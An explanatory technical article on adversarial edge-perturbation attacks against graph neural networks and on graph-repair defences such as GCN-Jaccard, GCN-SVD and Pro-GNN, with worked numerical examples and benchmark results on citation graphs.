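# Adversarial defences that repair the graph for graph neural networks: Pro-GNN, test-time graph transformation and the cost of scaling them

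## How can a few changed edges mislead a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes linked by edges. It computes an output for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. Engineers apply GNNs to social networks, online shops, payment records and protein interactions. In several of these settings, spammers, fraudsters and sellers with fake reviews can gain from a wrong output and can create false links to cause one. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a handful of such changes is often enough to alter a GNN's output, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. One family of defences tries to find the false edges in the graph and remove them.

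The usual example is a citation graph, in which each node is a scientific paper and an edge links two papers when one cites the other. A paper's features are a long row of numbers, typically ones and zeros recording which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. The paper's class is its subject. In node classification, the task used throughout this field, the model is given the whole graph and all the features but the classes of only a few nodes, and has to predict the rest.

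The model's only inputs are two matrices. For a graph of N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is N × N, with a 1 in position (i, j) if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. Adding a false edge changes a 0 in A to a 1.

The edges help because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class is called homophily, and the homophily ratio is the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, report ratios of 0.80 for Cora and Pubmed and 0.74 for Citeseer, three citation graphs used in most of this research. Cora has seven classes, so randomly placed edges would give a ratio of about one in seven if the classes were equal in size.

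### What a graph convolutional network computes

The standard GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers, its formula is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

where

- Â is a rescaled adjacency matrix. Kipf and Welling first add a 1 at every diagonal position of A, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. They then divide entry (i, j) by √(dᵢ dⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, itself included.
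- W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the known classes.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities that sum to one, so Z holds a probability for every node and every class.

Each multiplication by Â replaces a node's row of numbers with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. This is called message passing, and it moves information one step along the edges in every layer. With two layers, a paper's predicted subject therefore depends on the papers it cites and the papers those cite.

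The weights in Â depend only on how many neighbours the nodes have. The formula doesn't test whether an edge is plausible, so a false edge counts as much as a true one.

### One edge, in numbers

Suppose each paper has a single feature, positive for papers that read like physics and negative for papers that read like biology, and the classifier puts the boundary at zero. A physics paper with the rather neutral value 0.1 has two physics neighbours, with values 0.3 and 0.2. Take a plain average in place of the GCN's weighted sum:

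(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.20

The average is positive and the classification correct. Now an attacker adds one edge, to a biology paper with the value −0.8:

(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8) / 4 = −0.05

The paper has crossed the boundary, although neither its text nor its real citations have changed. (The GCN's own weights give almost the same result, −0.06, if the three neighbours each have two links once the false edge is in place.)

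Deleting edges would have achieved much less here, because a deletion can only remove a neighbour's support, while an added edge can bring in a node from far across the boundary. The average is 0.15 without the stronger neighbour and 0.10 without either neighbour, both still on the correct side.

An attacker has more difficulty changing the predicted class of a node with many neighbours. If the same paper had ten physics neighbours with an average value of 0.25, the false edge would lower its average from 0.24 to 0.15, and the attacker would need four such edges to change its class. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found the same pattern in real graphs, where attacks pushed only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes into a wrong class, even with no defence.

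Real papers have hundreds or thousands of features, which makes edges even more attractive to an attacker. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that adding one edge shifts every feature in the sum, while editing one feature shifts only that feature. In their experiments, changing features alone generally failed to alter the target's class.

### Kinds of attack

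Attacks can happen before or after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from altered data. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which a model trained on clean data makes its predictions. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change also alters the weights that training will produce. Zügner and colleagues argue that it is also the natural threat for citation graphs, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training.

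Attacks also differ in scope. A local, or targeted, attack aims at one node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Both have a budget, which researchers usually state for global attacks as a perturbation rate, the number of changed edges as a share of all edges.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can see the graph and the known classes but not the model. The attacker therefore plans the changes on a stand-in model and hopes they also work on the real one. At the other extreme, the designer of an adaptive attack has full knowledge of the defence it will face.

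Three attacks recur in nearly every evaluation:

**Nettack**, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, is a local attack, meaning it targets the prediction for a single node. It looks for changes that maximise the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the node's original class. The changes must stay within the budget and keep the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have each number of neighbours) close to the original.

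*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces **Metattack**, a global poisoning attack. The attack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and looks for the matrix that gives the trained model the highest error.

**PGD attacks** are named after projected gradient descent, a general method for optimising under constraints that repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and returns to the nearest permitted point. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to graphs by letting each possible edge change take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, while keeping the total within the budget. The search minimises the model's margin in favour of the correct classes, and a random draw at the end turns the fractions back into whole edges. A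 defender can use the same method to repair a graph.

PGD in this form needs a number for every pair of nodes, which restricts it to small graphs. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues removed that limit in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* with PRBCD, a variant that handles a random block of pairs at a time.

In an experiment by Zügner and Günnemann, poisoning did almost all of its harm through the weights the model learned. They trained one model on the clean Cora-ML graph (a relative of Cora with 2,810 nodes) and another on a copy in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The weights from the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while the weights from the poisoned graph scored only 52% on the clean one. Cleaning the graph only after training will therefore leave most of the harm in place.

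### Why attackers link unlike nodes

In the worked example, the damage came from an edge to a node of another class. Zhu and colleagues proved a more general version of this for a simplified two-layer GNN without ReLU, on a graph where every node has the same share of same-class neighbours. If the graph is homophilous, a single change can raise the target's loss only if it reduces homophily, by adding a link to another class or removing one within the class. Many changes that reduce homophily still don't mislead the model. They also proved that changes to the target's own edges do more harm than changes further away.

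Their experiments with Nettack support this. They allowed one change per target and collected 150 changes on Cora that flipped a correct prediction. All but one added an edge, and all 150 reduced homophily. On Pubmed and Citeseer, every effective change added an edge between nodes of different classes.

An attacker who chose changes at random would also mostly add edges, because a typical node in Cora has about four edges to delete and nearly 2,500 absent ones to add. The nodes' classes are better evidence that the attack was selective than the share of additions is. If Cora's classes were equal in size, about one random pair in seven would share a class, but none of the 150 changes joined such a pair.

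On graphs without strong homophily, the rule needs a small correction because the attack exploits what the model computes about a node, whether or not it is correct. In a Facebook network where only 53% of edges join nodes of the same class, half of the effective changes linked nodes with the same true class, but in every case the GCN had predicted different classes for the two nodes.

Metattack fits the pattern more loosely. On Cora-ML, 71% of its changes added edges between classes and 15% deleted edges within a class, but 9% added edges within a class and 4% deleted edges between classes. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a simpler attack that uses every node's true class to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. At a 5% perturbation rate, this attack raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Joining nodes of different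 classes therefore does not fully explain Metattack's effect, and Zügner and Günnemann left open why its edges do so much more damage.

A defender repairing the graph cannot see most nodes' classes, so it has to judge edges by other signs, most obviously the nodes' features. When Wu and colleagues ran Nettack against a node with three neighbours, both edges it added led to nodes that shared no features with the target. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack also tends to link nodes whose features differ widely.

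### The test graphs and the size of the harm

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few citation graphs. The sizes below for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed come from Jin and colleagues. The Cora and Citeseer sizes cover only the largest connected part of each graph, and the full graphs are somewhat bigger. The figures for ogbn-arxiv, the usual large test case, come from Ngo and colleagues.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Mean neighbours per node |
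|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.5 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 13.8 |

The three small graphs are sparse, so one false edge makes up a large part of a node's neighbourhood. Results on these graphs probably overstate the danger to densely linked networks.

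Jin and colleagues measured how Metattack affects an undefended GCN on Cora. Accuracy fell from 83.5% on the clean graph to 76.6% at a perturbation rate of 5%, 65.1% at 15% and 47.5% at 25%, which is about 1,270 changed edges. The same network trained without edges, using only each paper's words, scored 62.1%. The poisoned graph therefore becomes worse than no graph somewhere between the 15% and 20% rates. On Pubmed this happens by the 5% rate, where the GCN's accuracy drops from 87.2% to 83.1%, below the 84.1% it achieves from the features alone.

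Ngo and colleagues changed only one edge per target, which is closer to a practical threat than rewriting a quarter of a citation graph. They chose 50 target nodes that the model had classified correctly, deliberately including well-connected ones, which earlier studies had tended to leave out. On Cora, single-edge changes chosen by Nettack caused the model to misclassify 30% of the targets in evasion attacks and 33% in poisoning attacks.

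A larger graph offers little protection. On ogbn-arxiv, an attack called SGA, which searches only the small subgraph around its target node, made the network misclassify 37% of targets by changing one edge and 59% by changing five.

### Where a defence can act

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences by whether they change the training, the architecture or the graph.

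Some defences change only the training, leaving the graph and the model's formula as they are, and aim for weights that are more robust to attack. Xu and colleagues, for instance, trained a GCN on graphs that their own PGD attack had altered to increase its errors. Other methods remove features at random during training and push the model towards consistent predictions.

Some defences change the architecture so that a node combines its neighbours differently. Geisler and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a smooth version of the median, which a single extreme neighbour can hardly move. In the worked example, the median of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.8 is 0.15, so the paper is still classified as physics. Other defences give less weight to neighbours whose features look dissimilar.

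Defences that repair the graph try to give the model a better adjacency matrix, so the GCN's formula can stay the same. In the worked example, a perfect repair would delete the false edge and bring the average back to 0.20. That edge is hard to identify because about a fifth of Cora's genuine edges, roughly 1,000, also join papers of different classes, so an unlikely-looking link is often a real citation.

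An early experiment by Wu and colleagues suggested that training itself could help to tell adversarial edges from genuine ones. They attacked one node of Cora-ML with Nettack, and the retrained GCN misclassified it with 99.8% confidence. When they let training adjust the edge weights as well as the network's weights, and changed nothing else, the GCN classified the node correctly with 91% confidence. Training had given low weights to most of the edges to neighbours with dissimilar features. The experiment covered only this node, chosen because the model had classified it most confidently before the attack. Pro-GNN, by Jin and colleagues, extends the idea to the whole adjacency matrix and adds explicit assumptions about what a clean graph looks like.

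## How does Pro-GNN rebuild the adjacency matrix?

Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix while it trains the network, an approach known as structure learning. It starts from the attacked graph and adjusts the strength of every possible link over many rounds. It assumes that in a clean graph each node has few links, the links follow a simple overall pattern of communities, and linked nodes have similar features. Two earlier defences each rely on one of these properties, GCN-Jaccard on feature similarity and GCN-SVD on the overall pattern, and both clean the graph once, before training.

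### GCN-Jaccard

Wu and colleagues concluded from their experiment with trainable edge weights that a defender could skip the training and measure the similarity of linked nodes directly. Their filter, which later papers call GCN-Jaccard, compares the word lists of two linked papers by their Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one of them)

Two papers with 20 words each that share four words have J = 4/36, or about 0.11. The filter computes J for every edge, deletes the edges where J is zero or below a small threshold, and leaves the rest unchanged. A GCN then trains on the remaining graph.

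The threshold has to be low because genuine neighbours often have little vocabulary in common. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, Nettack also deleted a genuine edge. Wu and colleagues counted the paper at the other end of that edge as similar to the target, although J was only 0.113. Jin and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 when they tuned the filter for comparison with Pro-GNN.

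Even a threshold of zero removes many adversarial edges. In a test by Wu and colleagues, Nettack attacked 40 nodes of Cora-ML, and the undefended GCN classified only one of them correctly. With the filter, it classified 24 correctly, and on Citeseer the number rose from one to 31. On clean graphs, the filter lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and raised it from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Some genuine edges also have a similarity of zero, but losing them does little harm, probably because averaging in the features of a very different paper blurs the node's own.

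GCN-Jaccard either keeps or removes each edge, independently of the others. With a threshold of zero, it keeps a false edge at full weight even if the two papers share only one word. It also can't restore an edge that the attacker deleted, and it doesn't work on a graph without node features.

### GCN-SVD

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, looked for signs of an attack in the adjacency matrix as a whole. Their tool was the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

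A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is an N × N matrix made from one column and one row of numbers, and the non-negative singular value σᵢ sets its strength. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the rank of the original matrix is the number of non-zero singular values. GCN-SVD keeps the r strongest components and trains a GCN on their sum. No matrix of rank r or less is closer to the original than this sum, measured by total squared difference.

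This might help because the strongest components of a real network's matrix may describe its communities, while the weak ones hold details and noise. In an idealised network of separate groups, every node links to itself and to every other node in its group. All nodes in a group then have identical rows in the matrix, so one component describes the whole group. A network of seven such groups has rank seven, however many nodes it contains.

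Nettack seemed to fit this pattern. Entezari and colleagues compared singular values before and after an attack and found that it changed the small ones but hardly moved the largest. They attributed this to the size of the attack. If an attacker changes n edges at one node, the largest singular value of the matrix of changes is √n. In their experiments, Nettack's budget was the target's number of neighbours plus two, so a node with three neighbours received five changes, and √5 is about 2.2. They argued that dropping every component with a singular value below σᵣ eliminates the attack if σᵣ is larger than √n. With r = 10, they estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in any of their three graphs had enough neighbours to violate this condition.

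This argument is incomplete because the components of the attacked matrix are not simply those of the clean matrix plus those of the attack. Part of a false edge can therefore end up in the strong components and remain in the rebuilt matrix, as happens in the four-node example below.

GCN-SVD recovered much of the accuracy lost to attacks but somewhat lowered accuracy on clean graphs. Entezari and colleagues tested ranks from 5 to 50, and rank 10 worked best. They applied the same truncation to the feature matrix. On Citeseer, Nettack cut the share of correctly classified targets from 83% to 2%, and GCN-SVD brought it back to 64%. Without an attack, GCN-SVD scored 80%. On Cora-ML, the drop on the clean graph was larger, from 82% to 76%.

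Ten components cannot describe all the genuine links among a few thousand papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the leading components usually have only a few large entries, so the truncated matrix mostly describes the links of a small number of nodes.

Both filters do worse against Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review from the group behind Pro-GNN, reports that Metattack at a 25% perturbation rate lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83% on the clean graph to 38%. Under the same attack, GCN-SVD reached 46% and GCN-Jaccard 65%.

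### What Metattack does to the matrix

Jin and colleagues designed Pro-GNN after comparing graphs before and after Metattack. The attack had enlarged the singular values of the adjacency matrix and quickly raised its rank. Deleting adversarial edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. Metattack also tended to link nodes with dissimilar features, which gave them another sign of adversarial edges.

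When all members of a community have the same row in the adjacency matrix, linking one member to an outsider makes that member's row different. Describing the new row takes an extra component, so the matrix's rank increases.

Counts from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* show the size of the effect on Cora, whose 2,485 nodes allow a rank of at most 2,485:

| Perturbation rate | Edges added | Edges deleted | Rank |
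|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,192 |
| 5% | 226 | 27 | 2,263 |
| 15% | 604 | 156 | 2,300 |
| 25% | 981 | 287 | 2,321 |

The attack does raise the rank, but the clean graph already has 88% of the maximum, so "low-rank" describes Cora only loosely. Rank is also a poor measure of heavy attacks, since the first 253 changes raised it by 71 and the next 1,015 by only 58. Pro-GNN partly avoids these problems by penalising the sizes of the singular values instead of counting the nonzero ones. This penalty can help even when the matrix has nearly full rank, provided that the attack has inflated the singular values more than genuine links do.

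### The objective, term by term

Pro-GNN looks for a new adjacency matrix S and network weights θ that together minimise

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖\* + λ·tr(XᵀLX) + γ·(classification loss)

A is the attacked adjacency matrix, X is the feature matrix, and S is the repaired adjacency matrix. S must be symmetric, with all entries between 0 and 1, so an edge can have any strength in that range. The user has to tune α, β, λ and γ, which set the importance of each term.

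The term **‖A − S‖²** keeps the rebuilt matrix S close to the given matrix A. It is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, and it reflects the assumption that the attacker has changed only a small part of the graph, so most of A is correct. Deleting an edge adds 2 to the sum, because each edge occupies two entries, while halving its strength adds 0.5. The term therefore favours weakening many edges a little over deleting a few.

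The sparsity term, ‖S‖₁, is the l1 norm of S, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. It pulls large and small entries towards zero with equal strength, so small ones reach exactly zero. A penalty on squared entries would not do this, because its pull weakens as an entry shrinks.

Pro-GNN pushes S towards low rank by penalising its nuclear norm, ‖S‖\*, which is the sum of its singular values. Rank is hard to minimise directly because it changes only in whole numbers, so it doesn't show whether a small change in S has brought it closer to a lower rank. The nuclear norm changes continuously, and minimising it drives small singular values to zero, just as minimising the l1 norm does with small entries.

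**Feature smoothness, tr(XᵀLX).** Here L is the graph Laplacian, D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength. The trace looks opaque, but it equals a simple sum:

tr(XᵀLX) = ½ Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

Every edge adds its strength times the squared distance between the features of its two nodes. Jin and colleagues first divide each node's features by the square root of the total strength of its edges, so the result depends less on how well connected the nodes are.

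In the earlier example with one feature per paper, the genuine edges from the physics paper to its neighbours would add 0.04 and 0.01, and the false edge to the biology paper would add 0.81. Real word lists separate genuine edges from false ones much less cleanly. For features of ones and zeros, the squared distance is the number of words that occur in only one of the two papers. If both papers have 20 words, the distance is 32 when they share four words and 40 when they share none. A penalty strong enough to remove an edge between papers that share no words would also considerably weaken an edge between papers that share four.

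In *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) analysed an idealised graph in which nodes differ in features only if they differ in class. They proved that adding an edge between classes in such a graph, or deleting one within a class, increases the average feature difference around a node.

The **classification loss** is the GCN's ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes, computed on S in place of A. It is the only term that involves the network's weights.

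Jin and colleagues also tested these terms one at a time, setting the weights of the other three to zero. The nuclear norm helped most under Metattack on Cora and Citeseer, and feature smoothness also gave large gains over the plain GCN. Sparsity helped only when the graph was heavily poisoned. Adjusting the graph with the classification loss alone worked better under light attacks than heavy ones.

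Weighting any structural penalty too heavily does harm. As α or λ grows without limit, the best solution is an S of all zeros, which is a graph with no edges.

### One round of the algorithm

Pro-GNN starts with S equal to the attacked matrix A and random network weights. Each round then takes five steps, in which η is the step size:

1. **Gradient step.** Move S a short way downhill on the closeness, smoothness and classification terms together.
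2. **Singular-value shrinkage.** Compute the SVD of S, subtract ηβ from every singular value, set any negative result to zero, and put the matrix back together.
3. **Entrywise shrinkage.** Move every entry of S towards zero by ηα, and set it to zero if it would cross.
4. **Symmetry and clipping.** Replace S with the average of S and its transpose, then raise negative entries to 0 and lower entries above 1 to 1.
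5. **Network update.** Hold S fixed and train the GCN's weights on it for a few ordinary steps.

The rounds repeat until a stopping condition is met, and the result is both a repaired graph and a GCN trained on it.

In the gradient step, the closeness term moves each entry back towards its value in A. The smoothness term lowers the entries of node pairs with dissimilar features. The classification term can raise or lower an entry, depending on how a stronger link would affect the loss. It can raise entries that are zero in A, so Pro-GNN, unlike GCN-Jaccard, can in principle restore an edge that the attacker deleted.

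The l1 and nuclear norms need separate steps because they have kinks. The absolute value of an entry has no slope at zero, which is exactly where the method wants many entries to end up. The standard remedy is a proximal step. Given a matrix Z and a penalty R, it finds the matrix S that minimises

½‖S − Z‖² + R(S)

The solution is a simple formula for these two penalties, though for many others finding it would be another hard problem. The formula is the subtraction in step 2 for the nuclear norm and the subtraction in step 3 for the l1 norm.

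Richard, Savalle and Vayatis (2012), in *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices*, had already combined the sparsity and low-rank penalties, using the same cycle as Pro-GNN of a gradient step, two shrinkage steps and a projection. They noted that low-rank estimates are generally not sparse, while entrywise penalties do not account for the matrix's global structure. One intended use was cleaning a graph with both false and missing edges. Pro-GNN adds the features, the classification loss and the graph neural network to their method.

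Each round changes the matrix only slightly. With a step size of 0.01, even a β of 5, the largest that Jin and colleagues tried in their sensitivity test, takes only 0.05 off each singular value. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the public code as also using momentum in the gradient step, which carries over part of the previous step's movement. Each round needs a new SVD of the whole matrix, which takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

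### The shrinkage steps on four nodes

In a small graph of four nodes, nodes 1 and 2 are linked, nodes 3 and 4 are linked, and every node has a link to itself (a self-loop). The adjacency matrix has two 2 × 2 blocks of ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm, their sum, is 4.

An attacker now links nodes 2 and 3. The singular values become 2.618, 1.618, 0.618 and 0.382, so the rank doubles to 4 and the nuclear norm rises to 5.236.

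Suppose that step 2 subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, far more than Pro-GNN would subtract in one round, and that step 3 then subtracts 0.2 from each entry. The singular values after step 2 are 2.118, 1.118, 0.118 and 0, and the links change as follows:

| Link | Attacked graph | After singular-value shrinkage | After entrywise shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True edges (1–2 and 3–4) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
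| False edge (2–3) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Unlinked nodes with a common neighbour (1–3 and 2–4) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The two end nodes (1–4) | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Singular-value shrinkage weakens the false edge more than the true ones because the false edge depends more on the two small components. It also creates weights of about 0.20 between nodes that were never linked but share a neighbour. A missing edge would be plausible between such nodes, and Richard and colleagues used the same effect to predict undiscovered links. In this example, the new weights are spurious, and the l1 step removes them.

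The two steps partly counteract each other. Singular-value shrinkage reduces the matrix to rank 3, but the entrywise step brings it back to rank 4, with singular values of about 1.45, 0.92, 0.21 and 0.17. Pro-GNN has to alternate between the steps over many rounds to find a compromise.

These steps have weakened the false edge to 0.45 but not removed it. In the next round, the closeness term would pull it back towards 1 along with the true edges, since A has a 1 for each of them. If the two pairs have different features, the smoothness term counteracts this by weakening the false edge but not the true ones.

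GCN-SVD with r = 2 would keep the components with singular values 2.618 and 1.618 at full strength and drop the other two, leaving the true edges at 0.95 and the false one at 0.72. By the argument of Entezari and colleagues, the attack should have disappeared, because the matrix of the attacker's changes has a largest singular value of 1, well below the 1.618 of the weakest component kept.

The outcome also depends on the self-loops. Pro-GNN shrinks the matrix before the GCN adds them, and without them the matrix for the two pairs already has full rank, with all four singular values equal to 1. The false edge still increases the nuclear norm, from 4 to 4.472, but subtracting 0.5 from each singular value now leaves the true edges at 0.55 and the false edge at 0.78. This happens because the false edge makes nodes 2 and 3 the best connected in the graph, so the strongest components centre on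 them. Singular-value shrinkage therefore preserves whatever fits the dominant pattern. In large, dense communities that pattern comes from genuine edges, but in a sparse graph it may not.

Jin and colleagues tested the complete method on two real graphs, Pubmed and Polblogs (a network of 1,222 political blogs), after attacking them with Metattack. In both cases, adversarial edges had much smaller weights in the learned matrix S than genuine edges did. Polblogs has no node features, so the separation there must have come from terms other than feature smoothness.

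### Why Pro-GNN learns the graph and the weights together

Pro-GNN repairs the graph and trains the GCN together, so the classification loss influences which edges are kept. Jin and colleagues argued that if the graph were repaired first, using the structural terms alone, it might fit the structural assumptions well but suit the classification task badly. Including the classification loss can preserve links that help the GCN predict the known classes, even if those links look unusual. The loss also counters the attack directly, because the attacker chose the false edges to increase classification error.

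They tested the two-stage design on Cora under Metattack. The figures for the undefended GCN come from the same set of experiments:

| Perturbation rate | Undefended GCN | Two-stage repair | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 70.6% | 69.7% |

At the 5% rate, the two-stage repair performed worse than no repair. The structural penalties also weaken genuine edges, and under a light attack this probably does more harm than weakening the few false edges does good. Joint learning avoided this loss, but its advantage over the two-stage design had almost disappeared at 15%, and at 25% the two-stage design was slightly ahead.

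The limited reach of the classification loss may explain part of this pattern. Jin and colleagues gave the model the classes of only 10% of the nodes, about 250 papers in Cora. Information travels only two steps in a two-layer GCN, so the loss carries little information about links further from these papers. Under a heavy attack, the model may also learn to fit the known classes on a bad graph, and the loss then does little to correct the graph.

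### What the method assumes

The smoothness term relies on homophily, or at least on linked nodes having similar features. In a payment network where fraudsters deal mostly with ordinary customers, it would weaken the links that expose the fraud. *GARNET* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier defences in general and reports that they perform rather poorly on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. The low-rank term is less restrictive. If every buyer in a market dealt with every seller and nobody else, the adjacency matrix would have rank 2 even though every edge joined a buyer to a seller.

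Pro-GNN also needs informative features that the attacker has not changed. Jin and colleagues define the problem as one where only the edges are poisoned. An attacker who could edit the text of two papers to make them more alike would lower the smoothness penalty on a false edge between them. Few defences address this threat. Of the seven popular defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues selected for testing, only GCN-SVD was meant to resist changes to features, and in their preliminary experiments it did not considerably outperform an undefended GCN.

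The low-rank assumption is harder to judge. The nuclear norm was the most useful single penalty in the tests by Jin and colleagues, even though Cora's matrix has nearly full rank. But the theory behind the penalty concerns random errors, whereas an attacker chooses edges deliberately and can take the spectrum into account. Richard and colleagues proved their error bound for noise that is independent across entries and has zero mean, and they tested the method on a university's Facebook network after flipping links at random.

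Entezari and colleagues built an attack of this kind, called LowBlow, which modifies Nettack's changes so that they affect the strong components. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD correctly classified 64% of targets under Nettack but only 31% under LowBlow. But LowBlow was easier to notice because it changed the number of links of the best-connected nodes. When Entezari and colleagues restricted it to changes that preserved the degree distribution, its effect moved back to the weak components. This suggests that, at least for attacks derived from Nettack, avoiding detection by degree conflicts with avoiding the low-rank filter.

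Later defences have kept these assumptions. According to *RGDM* (2026), research on defending graphs has focused mainly on reducing the rank of the adjacency matrix. The method of Yang and colleagues reuses Pro-GNN's sparsity, low-rank, smoothness and classification terms, and its sequence of steps. It differs mainly in the closeness term, which also keeps the learned matrix near the second and sometimes the third power of the given one. An entry of the second power is large when two nodes have many neighbours in common. A single false edge between unrelated nodes changes few of these shared connections, so the second power should be a more reliable guide to the clean graph than the attacked edges.

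## How much accuracy does Pro-GNN save, and does the gain survive an informed attacker?

Pro-GNN saves a lot of accuracy when the attack is designed for an undefended network, but far less when it is designed for Pro-GNN itself. With a quarter of Cora's edges changed, Pro-GNN reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for a plain GCN. In a later test that attacked each model directly, its lead over the GCN stayed below three percentage points.

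### The tests of 2020

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the blog network Polblogs. They attacked each graph before training every model on it, so these are all poisoning attacks. They trained each model on the labels of a random 10% of the nodes, tuned it on another 10% and tested it on the remaining 80%. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

The attacks were not adapted to the defence. Metattack ran with its original settings, and its changes were chosen using a simplified GCN, regardless of which model would later be trained on the graph. Jin and colleagues used the most destructive variant of Metattack on three of the graphs. On Pubmed they used an approximation that needs less memory and time, so those results may understate the harm Metattack can do.

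The table shows accuracy with 25% of the edges changed, except in the first column of figures. The last column is for a GCN that ignores the graph and classifies each node from its own features.

| Graph | GCN, clean graph | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN | GCN without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
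| Polblogs | 95.7% | 49.2% | 48.7% | – | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% | 75.5% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 86.8% | 84.1% |

Polblogs has no node features, so GCN-Jaccard cannot run on it, and Pro-GNN ran there without its feature-smoothness term.

Pro-GNN beat the undefended GCN by 22 points on Cora and by 11 to 14 points on the other three graphs. It lost very little accuracy under lighter attacks. At the 5% rate on Cora, it stayed within a point of its accuracy on the clean graph, while the GCN lost seven points. The gain at that rate was largest on Polblogs, where the GCN scored 73.1% and Pro-GNN 93.3%. GCN-SVD also did well there, scoring 89.1%. Polblogs has only two classes and about 27 links per blog, so it probably fits the low-rank assumption much better than a sparse citation graph.

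Pro-GNN lost little accuracy on clean graphs. It scored half a point lower than the GCN on Cora and 2.5 points lower on Polblogs, but 1.3 points higher on Citeseer.

These figures depend on the experimental set-up more than the small spread between runs suggests. For the same attack on Cora, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review by the same research group, reports accuracy nine points lower for the undefended GCN and four points higher for GCN-Jaccard. A difference of a few points between defences tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

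The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the GCN, because Jin and colleagues tuned the defences on the validation nodes but ran the GCN with its default settings. Later work found that tuning alone can make a GCN considerably more robust.

### How much of the gain comes from the repaired graph?

A defence can score well on a poisoned graph by relying less on the edges. If Pro-GNN had deleted every edge in Cora, it would have become the network in the last column and scored 62.1%. That is 14.6 points above the undefended GCN, or about two-thirds of Pro-GNN's gain. The remaining 7.6 points must come from edges that Pro-GNN kept or restored.

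On Cora, a GCN with all the genuine edges is 21.4 percentage points more accurate than one with no edges. Under the heaviest attack, Pro-GNN preserved about 36% of that gain, compared with 63% on Citeseer and 86% on Pubmed. The Pubmed share amounts to little accuracy because even the clean graph adds only three points there, as the words in a paper are nearly enough to identify its subject.

On Polblogs, by contrast, a model without features or edges can do little better than guess between the two classes, so any accuracy above about 52% depends on the edges. At the 25% attack rate, Pro-GNN preserved 26% of the accuracy that the edges add. It did much better at 20%, with an accuracy of 79.6%, although its results varied widely between runs.

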